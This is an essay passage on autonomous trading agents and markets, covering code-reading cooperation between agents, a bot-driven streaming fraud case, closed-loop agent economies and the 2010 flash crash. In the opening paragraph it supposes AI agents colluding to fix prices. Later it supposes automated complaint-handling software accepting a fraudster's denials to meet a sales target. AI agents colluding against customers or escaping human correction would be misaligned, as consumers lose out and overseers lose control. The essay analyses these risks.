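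Software may also make some kinds of trust easier. Two agents could read each other's code before making a deal, which people can't do with each other's minds. In theory, this lets them cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each can be written to cooperate only with an agent that will do the same. The companies in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model could use such agents to stop themselves from automating too much, but also to fix prices.

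The Smith case shows that enforcement still depends heavily on finding a human being. Thousands of accounts with invented names got past the services' checks, and the contracts that banned bots didn't stop him. A criminal court eventually did, because it could take his money and put him in prison. If an ownerless company of the kind Bayern proposed had done the same thing, a court might have been able to take only its money.

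### What it would take to close the loop

None of these markets could have kept going without people. The booksellers' programs moved no money. Smith's bots took in money from human subscriptions, the futures traders exchanged claims on companies that sell mostly to people, and Anthropic's agents traded its employees' belongings. A group of machines can support itself only if it produces at least as much as it uses up. Alexander's mine does this by digging new ore, but a song that nobody hears gives other machines nothing they can use.

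Agents that traded electricity, computing power and repairs would be much closer to a closed loop, because agents use these things themselves. But the total value of payments between agents would be a poor way to tell whether a loop had formed. It could rise sharply because agents were passing the same money around, as the traders did with their 27,000 contracts, or because they were buying more groceries for families. A better measure would be how much of the spending ends with something a person uses, and how much the agents keep and reinvest.

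People or their rules also ended the trouble each time, but they might not always have the same advantages. A $23 million textbook is obviously a mistake, but a price that is 10% too high is harder to spot, as the employees with Haiku found. Smith's scheme lasted for years after the first warnings because he could lie about it and each victim lost so little. A company whose software handled such complaints by itself might have accepted his denials for longer, particularly if the bots' subscriptions were helping it meet a sales target.

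The five-second pause in 2010 worked because buyers came back. Some firms had staff who could take over from the programs, although they could track only some of the shares. If every firm had dismissed those staff and used similar software, all the programs might have stayed out of the market, and a pause of any length would have achieved little. The exchanges could also judge a fair price by looking up what each share had cost at 2:40. Regulators would have no such reference point if an economy drifted away from what people want over twenty years.
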